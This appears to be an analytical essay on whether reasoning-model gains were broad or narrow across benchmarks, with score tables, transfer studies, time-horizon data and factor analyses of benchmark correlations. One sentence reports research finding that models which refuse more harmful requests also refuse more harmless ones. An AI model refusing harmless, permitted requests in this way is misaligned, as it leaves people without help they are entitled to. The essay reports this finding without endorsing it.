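BIG-Bench Hard was a popular set of 23 varied reasoning tasks until the best models began scoring above 90% on it. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced each task with a harder one of the same general kind to create *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. They kept making the tasks harder until two Google models, one ordinary and one trained to reason, scored below 70% on every task. Nearly all the tasks have 200 questions, and a program can check every answer.

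The table compares GPT-4o with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, at its high thinking setting.

| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gain in points | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a very long list | 6.5% | 90.0% | 83.5 | 4.86 |
| Finding a meeting time in several calendars | 0.0% | 68.5% | 68.5 | no finite value |
| Arithmetic with newly invented operations | 5.5% | 73.0% | 67.5 | 3.84 |
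| Repairing a corrupted table and calculating from it | 0.5% | 59.5% | 59.0 | 5.68 |
| Tracking a changing collection of objects | 0.0% | 56.5% | 56.5 | no finite value |
| Sorting words by an altered alphabet | 22.0% | 77.5% | 55.5 | 2.50 |
| Finding the mistake in a bracket-matching solution | 8.0% | 55.0% | 47.0 | 2.64 |
| Judging whether a long logical expression is true | 22.5% | 67.0% | 44.5 | 1.94 |
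| Following repeated swaps | 14.0% | 49.5% | 35.5 | 1.80 |
| Logic puzzles with distracting clues | 32.0% | 67.5% | 35.5 | 1.48 |
| Following moves around a map | 14.0% | 48.5% | 34.5 | 1.76 |
| Calculating with dates | 45.5% | 76.5% | 31.0 | 1.36 |
| Recognising shapes from drawing commands | 22.5% | 52.5% | 30.0 | 1.34 |
| Working out who is telling the truth | 14.5% | 43.0% | 28.5 | 1.49 |
| Learning an invented rule for ordering adjectives | 7.5% | 32.0% | 24.5 | 1.76 |
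| Choosing films that a group would like | 61.0% | 84.0% | 23.0 | 1.21 |
| Reasoning from rules that conflict | 41.0% | 53.0% | 12.0 | 0.48 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 51.7% | 58.3% | 6.6 | 0.27 |
| Puzzles about unfamiliar languages | 15.5% | 17.0% | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| Sports knowledge | 25.0% | 26.5% | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| Judging what caused an event | 54.0% | 54.0% | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Choosing the funniest caption for a cartoon | 23.0% | 16.0% | −7.0 | −0.45 |
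| Spotting sarcasm on Reddit | 38.5% | 24.0% | −14.5 | −0.68 |

Kazemi and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gained most on formal problems and made limited progress on softer skills such as humour, common sense and causal judgement. To check this, the next table groups seven tasks as softer (films, pronouns, unfamiliar languages, sport, causes, cartoons and sarcasm). The other 16 have definite rules that a model can apply step by step.

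| Kind of task | Gained 0.5 log-odds or more | Median gain in points | Median log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 15 of 16 | 40.0 | 1.87 |
| Softer | 1 of 7 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| All | 16 of 23 | 31.0 | 1.49 |

The difference is very large, but it doesn't simply separate mathematics and coding from everything else. Finding a meeting time and working out who is lying are neither mathematics nor coding. If the eight tasks that involve arithmetic, geometry, tables or typical programming exercises count as mathematics and coding, o3-mini still clears the threshold on eight of the other 15. Its improvement over GPT-4o on this benchmark therefore narrowly meets the working definition of a broad jump.

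The headline averages make the jump look even bigger than the ordinary averages do. Over all questions, o3-mini averaged 54.2% and GPT-4o 22.3%. Kazemi and colleagues prefer the harmonic mean, which very low scores pull down sharply, and on that measure o3-mini scored 44.8 and GPT-4o 6.0. Most of the reduction in GPT-4o's score comes from three tasks on which it scored 0% or 0.5%.

The results at the bottom of the table are also open to doubt. With 200 questions, the fall on cartoon captions could easily be due to chance, though the fall on sarcasm is too large for that. The causal task may no longer measure progress, because seven quite different models all scored between 51.5% and 54.5% on it. People may disagree with some of the answer key.

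The biggest problem with comparing o3-mini to GPT-4o is that o3-mini is a smaller model. Small models contain less knowledge, which probably lowers their scores on sport and perhaps on humour, so the comparison mixes the effects of reasoning training and size.

DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, showed no consistent gain over GPT-4o on the softer tasks. It scored four points higher on sport and on unfamiliar languages, but ten points lower on sarcasm and slightly lower on films, pronouns and cartoons. Its results on formal tasks were also uneven, with 76.5% on counting objects but only 8% on the logic puzzles, where GPT-4o scored 32%. Kazemi and colleagues found that most scores below chance came from models that ran out of output space before answering.

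**Larger and smaller models.** Kazemi's team also compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with the smaller Flash-Lite. They report a similar but weaker pattern, with the larger model gaining least on humour, common sense and causal reasoning, and most on tasks with many steps. If this holds, the pattern isn't specific to reasoning training, since a larger model without that training improves most on the same kinds of tasks.

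The published scores give this only weak support. The larger model's median gain was 3.8 points on the formal tasks and 3.0 on the softer ones. Flash made one of its three biggest gains on sarcasm, where o3-mini lost the most. The correlation between the task rankings by gain in the two comparisons is only about 0.06 (1 would be a perfect match). It rises to about 0.3 without four tasks on which both Gemini models did little or no better than guessing. The formal tasks seem to have gained far more from reasoning training than from a modest increase in size.

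### Common sense looks better elsewhere

SimpleBench consists of common-sense problems that are easy for people but hard for models. Scores collected by Epoch AI allow comparisons between models of similar rank, rather than between a small reasoning model and a large non-reasoning one.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Scores | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1-preview | 18% and 42% | 1.19 |
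| GPT-4o mini | o1-mini | 11% and 18% | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 19% and 31% | 0.65 |

All three gains exceed the threshold. The third is the most informative because V3 and R1 share a base model. Model size also matters. o3-mini scored only 23% on SimpleBench, so comparing GPT-4o with o1 might have shown better results on the softer tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

But a similar gain was possible without reasoning training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, rose from 28% in June 2024 to 41% in its October update, matching o1-preview. Scores also didn't rise straight away on every test of everyday understanding. On a test of simple physical scenes shown in pictures, GPT-4o scored 40%, o1 37% and o3 52%.

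### What written working does for an ordinary model

Before reasoning models existed, researchers had found that asking ordinary models to write out their working affected formal and softer tasks differently. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, published in the month that OpenAI released o1-preview. They searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared it with asking for the answer directly, with 1,218 comparisons in all.

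Writing out the working raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as following an algorithm), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. Many of the other tasks where it did help turned out to contain some hidden logic or arithmetic. One was a set of moral questions from MMLU, each covering two scenarios, so the model has to combine two answers.

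The team then ran its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Writing out the working before answering raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of primary-school math word problems, and 41.6 points on MATH. It made almost no difference on tests of common sense, reading comprehension or identifying what a pronoun refers to.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" sorted MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with one accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from having the model write out its reasoning. An equals sign is a crude marker of calculation, but this is strong evidence that a higher score on a general knowledge test can come almost entirely from the questions that involve calculation. It fits o1's results on GPQA, where scores rose much more in physics than in biology.

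To find out why written working helps, Sprague and colleagues split problem-solving into planning and execution. They had the model write a plan, such as a short program for a word problem, and then tried three ways of carrying it out. Answering straight from the plan helped little. Working through the plan step by step helped much more, and running it with ordinary software usually did best. Written working therefore helps mainly by letting the model keep track of intermediate results, and questions about what people usually do in a situation involve few of them.

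This result comes from prompting, though, whereas o1 was trained at length to use its step-by-step reasoning. Sprague's team suggested that models trained more heavily for it might do better on softer problems, and the SimpleBench scores suggest that they were at least partly right. Even with prompting alone, 59 of the roughly 180 comparisons on softer tasks showed a statistically significant gain. But 26 of the 59 were on MMLU and its harder version, where the gain came mainly from mathematics.

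### Training on mathematics alone

If reasoning training teaches a general skill, a model trained only on mathematics should improve at other things. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. They used the same mathematics problems in two ways:

- In the imitation version, a larger model solved the problems, and the smaller one learned to reproduce its correct solutions word by word.
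- In the reinforcement learning version, the model made its own attempts and got a reward for each right answer.

The last column gives the gain from reinforcement learning over the base model.

| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% | 2.13 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% | 1.55 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% | 0.61 |
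| LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% | 0.48 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% | 2.76 |
| HeadQA, healthcare exams | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% | 0.11 |
| CoQA, questions in conversation | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% | 1.26 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% | 0.31 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% | 0.04 |
| HaluEval, spotting invented claims | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% | 0.21 |

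Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised all eight scores outside mathematics, though only three cleared the threshold. Imitation lowered six of the eight, some of them severely. Huan and colleagues found the same tendency in a survey of more than 20 published reasoning models, where training method predicted transfer better than model size or design did.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning only strengthens what the model already does, while imitation forces it to copy another model's behavior. The reinforcement-learning model's word-by-word predictions did stay much closer to the original model's. The measure of how far the model's internal activity shifted is less convincing. On the non-reasoning tests, the average shift was nearly the same for reinforcement learning (36.9) and imitation (38.2), even though the scores were very far apart.

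The size of the transfer is also doubtful. Huan's team measure it with an index:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

A relative gain is the rise divided by the starting score, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the index. The index is 29.3 on the four non-reasoning tests, and 88% of that comes from CoQA. The Qwen base model scored 10% on CoQA, which is strange for a modern model, since even the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 65 by a more lenient measure. The Qwen model had probably not learned to give its answers in the expected form, so some of the apparent transfer is just learning how to answer a question. The same applies to planning, where every kind of training, including imitation of solutions without long reasoning, lifted the score to between 65% and 70%.

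The reinforcement-learning model improved on all six tests other than CoQA and ACPBench, but the transfer was modest, with gains of 0.04 to 0.61 log-odds.

There are exceptions to the rule that reinforcement learning transfers to other tasks and imitation doesn't. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning by imitation, and its instruction-following score rose by 21 points, while R1-Zero's fell after pure reinforcement learning. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) found that imitation on mathematics problems lowered scores on nearly all general reasoning tasks, but that models trained on more varied material did better. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) instead found gains from supervised training on mathematics alone, using a method for tuning models that answer without thinking first. The tuned models beat ordinary direct answers in 25 of 30 comparisons on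 GPQA, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. The training material and the starting model seem to matter as much as the method.

### Law, medicine and finance

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most pessimistic results. It compared 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning against the models they were made from, on 16 benchmarks that included law, medicine and finance. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the fields each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Models trained on mathematics, coding or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in coding, but lost 0.3 on a group of tests covering law, medicine, finance and fact-checking.

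In a follow-up experiment, they trained separate copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems in mathematics, coding, or other subjects that need knowledge. Training on mathematics improved coding scores, but training on either mathematics or coding lowered scores on the knowledge tests.

The measurements are too poor for this to be strong evidence of a concentrated gain. In the comparison of published models, eight of the 18 got worse even in the fields they had trained on, so these are poor examples of successful reasoning training. Some scores are also strange. One finance model's score on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about medical research, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. Random guessing would score about 33%, so both versions must usually have failed to give an answer that the marking program recognised.

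The experiment started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating R1. Its results therefore show how further mathematics training affects a small reasoning model, which may be very different from how a first round affects a large ordinary model. The model trained on knowledge questions got worse at answering them, so the failure of mathematics training to help with those questions is little evidence about transfer.

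Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with another algorithm and another starting model, and report that transfer stayed weak. However, when they started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was not already a reasoning model, scores outside mathematics rose by a small but statistically significant 1.4 points. This result is closer to what Huan's team found.

### Time horizons in different fields

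Another way to compare fields is by how long a task a model can manage. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the group's time-horizon measure from software to other kinds of work. Leaving out a correction for guessing, the method uses this curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β log₂(h/t)))

Here h is the model's time horizon, t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how strongly length affects difficulty. On METR's own tasks, β averages about 0.6. At that value, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, 35% for a two-hour task and 23% for a four-hour task. Doubling the horizon raises the log-odds of success on every task by 0.6, slightly more than the threshold for a broad jump.

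In mid-2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and software, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

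Progress was uneven, but computer use still improved. The short horizon on computer use may partly reflect clumsy tools, since the OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on OSWorld, about the same as the 72.4% that METR's post gives for people, although the benchmark has changed since its release.

The estimates are rough. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its usual tasks, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That much uncertainty could explain a twofold gap, but a gap of 40 to 100 times is far too large.

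The choice of fields is a more serious limitation. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and mark, which makes them easy to train on too, and METR suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. It notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test. The comparison also tracks progress by date, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning training from that of other improvements.

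### Ability profiles

The ADeLe project sorts individual questions by what they demand rather than by subject. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention, several kinds of knowledge, and understanding what other people believe. GPT-4o rated 16,108 benchmark questions on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people.

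A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. To keep other demands from interfering, the team used only questions whose other ratings were no higher than their rating on the scale being measured. When measuring logic, for example, they left out any question rated 4 for logic and 5 for chemistry.

The 15 models included GPT-4o, o1, o1-mini and four small models trained on R1's outputs. As expected, the reasoning models were better at logic and quantities. They were also better at picking out relevant information and at understanding other minds. On those two scales, ordinary models generally levelled off around level 4, while the reasoning models still answered some of the hardest questions correctly. Knowledge depended mainly on a model's size, which supports the suspicion that o3-mini did poorly on sport more because of its size than its training.

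This is the best evidence for gains in social understanding, but it is limited. Zhou and colleagues had only about 300 questions about other people's mental states, and they urge caution. Many such questions are partly logic puzzles. In the classic example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Writing out the steps helps with tracking who saw what, but that is quite different from noticing sarcasm.

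The comparison isn't controlled either, because none of the 15 models is an ordinary Qwen model of the kind the four small reasoning models came from. Microsoft's *ADeLe* extends the claim to GPT-5, describing it as better than standard models at interpreting what users want. But the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models have appeared since it built the first version of ADeLe.

### "Concentrated" or "broad but uneven"?

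The best argument that the gains were concentrated is that they were largest on tasks whose answers a program can check, which are the tasks the training rewards. Mathematics and coding accounted for more than half of R1's total gain over V3. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the median gain was 40 points for formal tasks and 1.5 for softer ones. People preferred GPT-4o to o1-preview for personal writing, and factual recall barely changed. On this view, a rise on a general test such as MMLU comes mostly from questions that involve calculation.

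Automatic marking alone does not easily explain where reasoning models improved. Common-sense scores more than doubled between GPT-4o and o1-preview, and R1-Zero, which had no general training, did much better than V3 at questions on long documents. If automatic marking were the only cause, coding tests should have been among the first to gain. Yet o1 earned no more than GPT-4o on paid software jobs, and progress on WeirdML did not speed up.

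The argument that the gains were "broad but uneven" rests on how many different tasks improved. o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of 57 MMLU subjects. o3-mini made large gains at planning meetings, following a map and detecting liars, none of which is mathematics or programming in the usual sense. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised all eight other scores that Huan's team measured. Computer use improved about as fast as mathematics, though from a much lower level.

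Anyone who holds this view has to explain the drop in sarcasm scores, the flat scores on questions about causes, and the losses that Hu's team found in law, medicine and finance. Small models, disputed answer keys and badly formatted answers could explain much of this. They can't explain the writing result, because o1-preview wasn't a small model and people judged the writing.

"Broad but uneven" is the better description of the 2024 and 2025 models, as long as "broad" means many kinds of multi-step problems with definite answers. Calling the gains broad would be misleading for writing, humour or recall, and the evidence on professional judgement is too poor to tell whether the word applies there.

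The imbalance may also be shrinking. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra gained about as much in other areas as in mathematics and coding, though its results on independent tests of office work were mixed.

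## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most others, even though reasoning models improved much more on formal problems than on humour or recall. This may be because a single advance tends to raise scores on all benchmarks, which would make sudden broad jumps more likely. It may also simply be because newer models are better than older ones.

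### Correlations and principal components

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). Rank correlation looks only at the order of the models. If d is the difference between a model's ranks on two tests, and there are n models, then:

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here are five invented models, with 5 as the best rank:

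| Model | Mathematics | Law | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Two pairs of neighbours swap places between the tests, so Σd² is 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. In this example, the first component is the sum of the two ranks and the second is the difference between them. The squared distances from the average add up to 36 for the sum and 4 for the difference, so the first component accounts for 90% of the variation. The first component measures how good a model is overall, and the second measures whether it is relatively better at mathematics or law.

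Real benchmarks are almost as closely related. Epoch AI compared 15 of them and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Models' ranking on a coding test therefore predicts their ranking on a mathematics test nearly as well as their ranking on another mathematics test does. The individual correlations are rough because some pairs had only five models in common. With five models, chance alone produces a rank correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in 15.

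In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance. If 20 benchmarks were unrelated, each component would explain about 5%. The weights he lists for the first component are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so it is close to a plain average of all the benchmark scores.

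The second component separates agentic work, in which a model carries out a task step by step, from vision and mathematics. Its largest weights include positive ones for The Agent Company, a test of office work (0.42), and OSWorld (0.35), and negative ones for VideoMME, which uses videos (−0.35), and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Burnham named it "Claudiness".

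This second pattern is only slightly stronger than random data would produce. Burnham also had to estimate many missing scores from similar cases, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

### Levels and changes

Models score higher than those released years earlier on almost every test, and this alone can produce high correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any other test would rank those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

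Suppose a developer releases seven models and improves one subject at a time:

| Release | Mathematics | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 32% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 32% | 32% | 20% |
| 4 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 5 | 44% | 32% | 32% |
| 6 | 44% | 44% | 32% |
| 7 | 44% | 44% | 44% |

No release improved more than one test, so the changes in score from one release to the next have a correlation of −0.5 between tests. Yet the correlations between the three sets of scores themselves are 0.81, 0.81 and 0.75, and the first principal component accounts for 86% of the variance.

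A second developer could start and finish with the same scores but make all its progress at releases 4 and 7, gaining 12 points on all three tests each time. Both its scores and its score changes would then have a correlation of 1 between tests. Scores are highly correlated for both developers, but only the second had broad jumps, so the correlation of changes is the relevant one for judging how likely such jumps are.

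Four of the comparisons made earlier include both GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, which allows a crude check. The table gives the log-odds gains.

| Comparison | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| o1 to o3 | 0.38 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 0.49 | 1.30 |

Across the seven models, log-odds scores on the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.94, but the four pairs of gains have a correlation of −0.65. Four comparisons are far too few to establish a negative relationship, and the two tests differed in how much room for improvement was left. Still, both scores rose in all four comparisons, and the sizes of the gains clearly did not match.

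Published research only partly answers this question. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) followed successive models within three families and observed that a gain on one benchmark generally came with gains on others of the same type. It does not calculate a correlation between the changes, and it barely addresses whether gains in one subject come with gains in another.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, instead removed the time trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysing how far each model was above or below it. With 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the remaining correlations averaged 0.71. A shared straight-line trend therefore explains only a small part of the pattern. In the invented example above, removing the trend would leave correlations averaging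 about −0.5.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) made a similar adjustment with 96 model configurations (each a model at one thinking setting) on 12 benchmarks. After the adjustment, the first factor accounted for 59.6% of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the true effect could be zero or quite large.

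Both adjustments mostly compare models from different developers, and neither measures changes between successive models. A rich company may be ahead of the trend on every test because it pays for work on all of them. Its models would keep the correlations high even if each new release improved in only one subject.

### How many abilities?

Researchers have also used factor analysis to work out how many distinct abilities lie behind the scores. It resembles principal component analysis but tries to separate the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test.

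*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one dominant factor, as did *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) used three principal components. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford thesis on whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are supposed to, used five factors.

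| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | about 30 | Three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One large factor with 66% of the variance, and a smaller one |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | Three components: general (about 80%), reasoning and programming |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of the variance |
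| Kearns | large leaderboard sample | 19 | Five factors, one of them dominant in the raw scores |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One factor |

Most of these results include one factor or component that is much larger than the rest, so they disagree less than the different numbers of factors or components suggest. Even Ilić and Gignac's one-factor result is a simplification, because a single-factor model fitted their data poorly and they added a smaller factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

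The number of factors researchers count depends on how strong a factor must be for them to keep it. Under a common older rule, they keep any factor that explains more variance than a single test does. Under a stricter method, parallel analysis, they keep only factors stronger than those in random data of the same size. Zhu notes that Maimon and colleagues used the older rule and a target for total variance explained, and found eight factors in 60 models' scores on 44 benchmarks.

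The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are included. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between scores on MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, among 188 selected models. Across all 4,576 models on the same leaderboard, the correlation was about +0.5. The selected group had a different mix of model sizes, which explains most of the reversal.

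Burnell's team had only 29 language models, all released before GPT-4, and their three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. Adding people to the sample changes the results even more. Most people find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models do well on GPQA and struggle with ARC-AGI, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests.

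A factor can appear only if the tests measure it. Burnell's "language modelling" factor came from text-prediction tests, which most later studies left out.

Tests can also agree because they have the same format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as measuring the same thing. Multiple-choice tests tended to agree with each other, as did tests in which another language model judged the answers.

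But not all scores rise together. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so their scores on the two kinds of test move in opposite directions. In general, scores on safety tests were much less correlated with each other than scores on capability tests were.

Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so many scores are missing. Burnham filled the gaps with estimates, while Zhu discarded incomplete rows, which cut the sample from 421 configurations to 96. A 2026 Bayesian extension of the ECI has four axes, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests, but only 6% of its table contained scores. Without added assumptions, for example that experts do at least as well as average people, repeated runs produced different axes. The four axes describe the data reasonably well,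 but they are weak evidence that models have exactly four abilities.

Larger models, like newer ones, tend to do better at everything. When Kearns adjusted scores on 19 reasoning tasks for parameter count, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for model size.

His factor results support this less clearly. In the raw scores, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. After he converted the scores to a log-odds scale and added model size to the analysis, the two largest accounted for 41% and 36%. But the conversion alone gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so it seems to explain most of the change. The same kind of conversion had the opposite effect in Zhu's data, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

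It is also debatable whether an analysis of broad jumps should remove the effect of model size, because size, unlike the passage of time, was a common cause of GPT-3's gains on different benchmarks.

Krakauer argues that models specialise beneath the general factor, gaining in one area at the expense of another. His evidence is that the correlations remaining between his five benchmarks averaged −0.24 after he removed the first component. However, removing something close to an average makes negative correlations almost inevitable, since a model that scores above its own average on one test must score below it on another. With five tests, the expected figure is about −0.25 even without trade-offs.

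A single number summarizes the benchmark scores well, but the smaller factors contain some useful information. Zhu hid each of four tests of professional or agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those benchmarks explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically significant with the methods that predicted best, but it reversed with another family of methods.

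### "Deep" or "contingent"

Burnham describes two possible worlds in which one number would predict most scores. In the "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability that affects performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all the abilities.

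The correlations would look much the same under either explanation, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. One reason is that Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without similar investment there. He gives more weight to how much developers spend on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. They would have little reason to buy so much of it if improving one skill reliably improved the rest. But he accepts that developers could be spending this money and still getting good transfer between tasks.

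DeepSeek-R1 also fits the contingent explanation fairly well, since it improved little at software engineering, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning. GPT-3 best supports the deep explanation, because it improved at many tasks without separate training for each. Burnham similarly points out that early language models overtook many specialised systems. Huan's team found mostly small gains outside mathematics after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, a result that falls between the two explanations.

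More recent results also suggest some transfer. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch has never named and developers are unlikely to have trained on. On MirrorCode, where models build large software packages from scratch, they also do nearly as well in programming languages with little training data as in languages with more. Both are technical tasks, though, so they don't show that the gains extend to work that is harder to check.

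Epoch AI still considers the cause of the correlations an open question. It suggests that the underlying ability, if there is one, might be related to how long a model can keep reasoning coherently. The logarithm of METR's time horizon was highly correlated with the ECI until METR's tasks became too easy. This is consistent with Epoch's suggestion, but two measures that have both risen for years will be highly correlated even if they have different causes.

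A better test would be a benchmark for an unusual skill that developers had not trained their models for. A rise in its scores along with the others would support the deep explanation. Burnham points out that outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. Benchmarks that leading models fail also attract more attention, which could make models' abilities look more uneven than they are.

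The evidence so far seems to favour a mixture of explanations. The gains from pre-training larger models on more text fit the deep explanation more closely, while reinforcement learning has produced its largest gains on tasks close to those developers trained for.

The two explanations have different implications for future jumps. If the deep explanation is right, a single discovery aimed only at improving mathematics could also raise scores in law and medicine, and a sudden gain in mathematics would be a warning that other fields might jump too. If the contingent explanation is right, breadth depends on spending. Progress could stay broad for as long as developers can afford to work on every field, but fields that nobody funded would fall behind, and a fall in investment could make the gains narrower.

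A broad jump could still happen in the contingent world, because a developer can save up many separate improvements and release them in one model.

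## How often broad jumps have occurred

Seven releases have enough published scores for a benchmark-by-benchmark count against an earlier model from the same developer. For GPT-3, that earlier model is the small version closest in size to GPT-2. The table applies three definitions of a broad jump:

- **Loose:** at least half of all the benchmarks, and at least half of those outside mathematics and coding, gain 0.5 log-odds.
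- **Working:** at least two thirds of all the benchmarks, and more than half of those outside mathematics and coding, gain 0.5 log-odds.
- **Strict:** the same shares as the working definition, but each gain must be 1.0 log-odds, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.7.

| Release and earlier model | Gained 0.5 or more | Outside mathematics and coding | Median gain in points | Median log-odds gain | Loose | Working | Strict |
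|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020), small version | 34 of 45 | 24 of 35 | 14.8 | 1.01 | yes | yes | no |
| GPT-4 (2023), GPT-3.5 | 15 of 16 | 10 of 11 | 17.9 | 1.20 | yes | yes | yes |
| o1 (2024), GPT-4o | 12 of 19 | 9 of 13 | about 13 | 0.73 | yes | no | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025), V3 | 10 of 19 | 6 of 13 | 6.8 | 0.51 | no | no | no |
| o3 (2025), o1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 6.0 | 0.38 | no | no | no |
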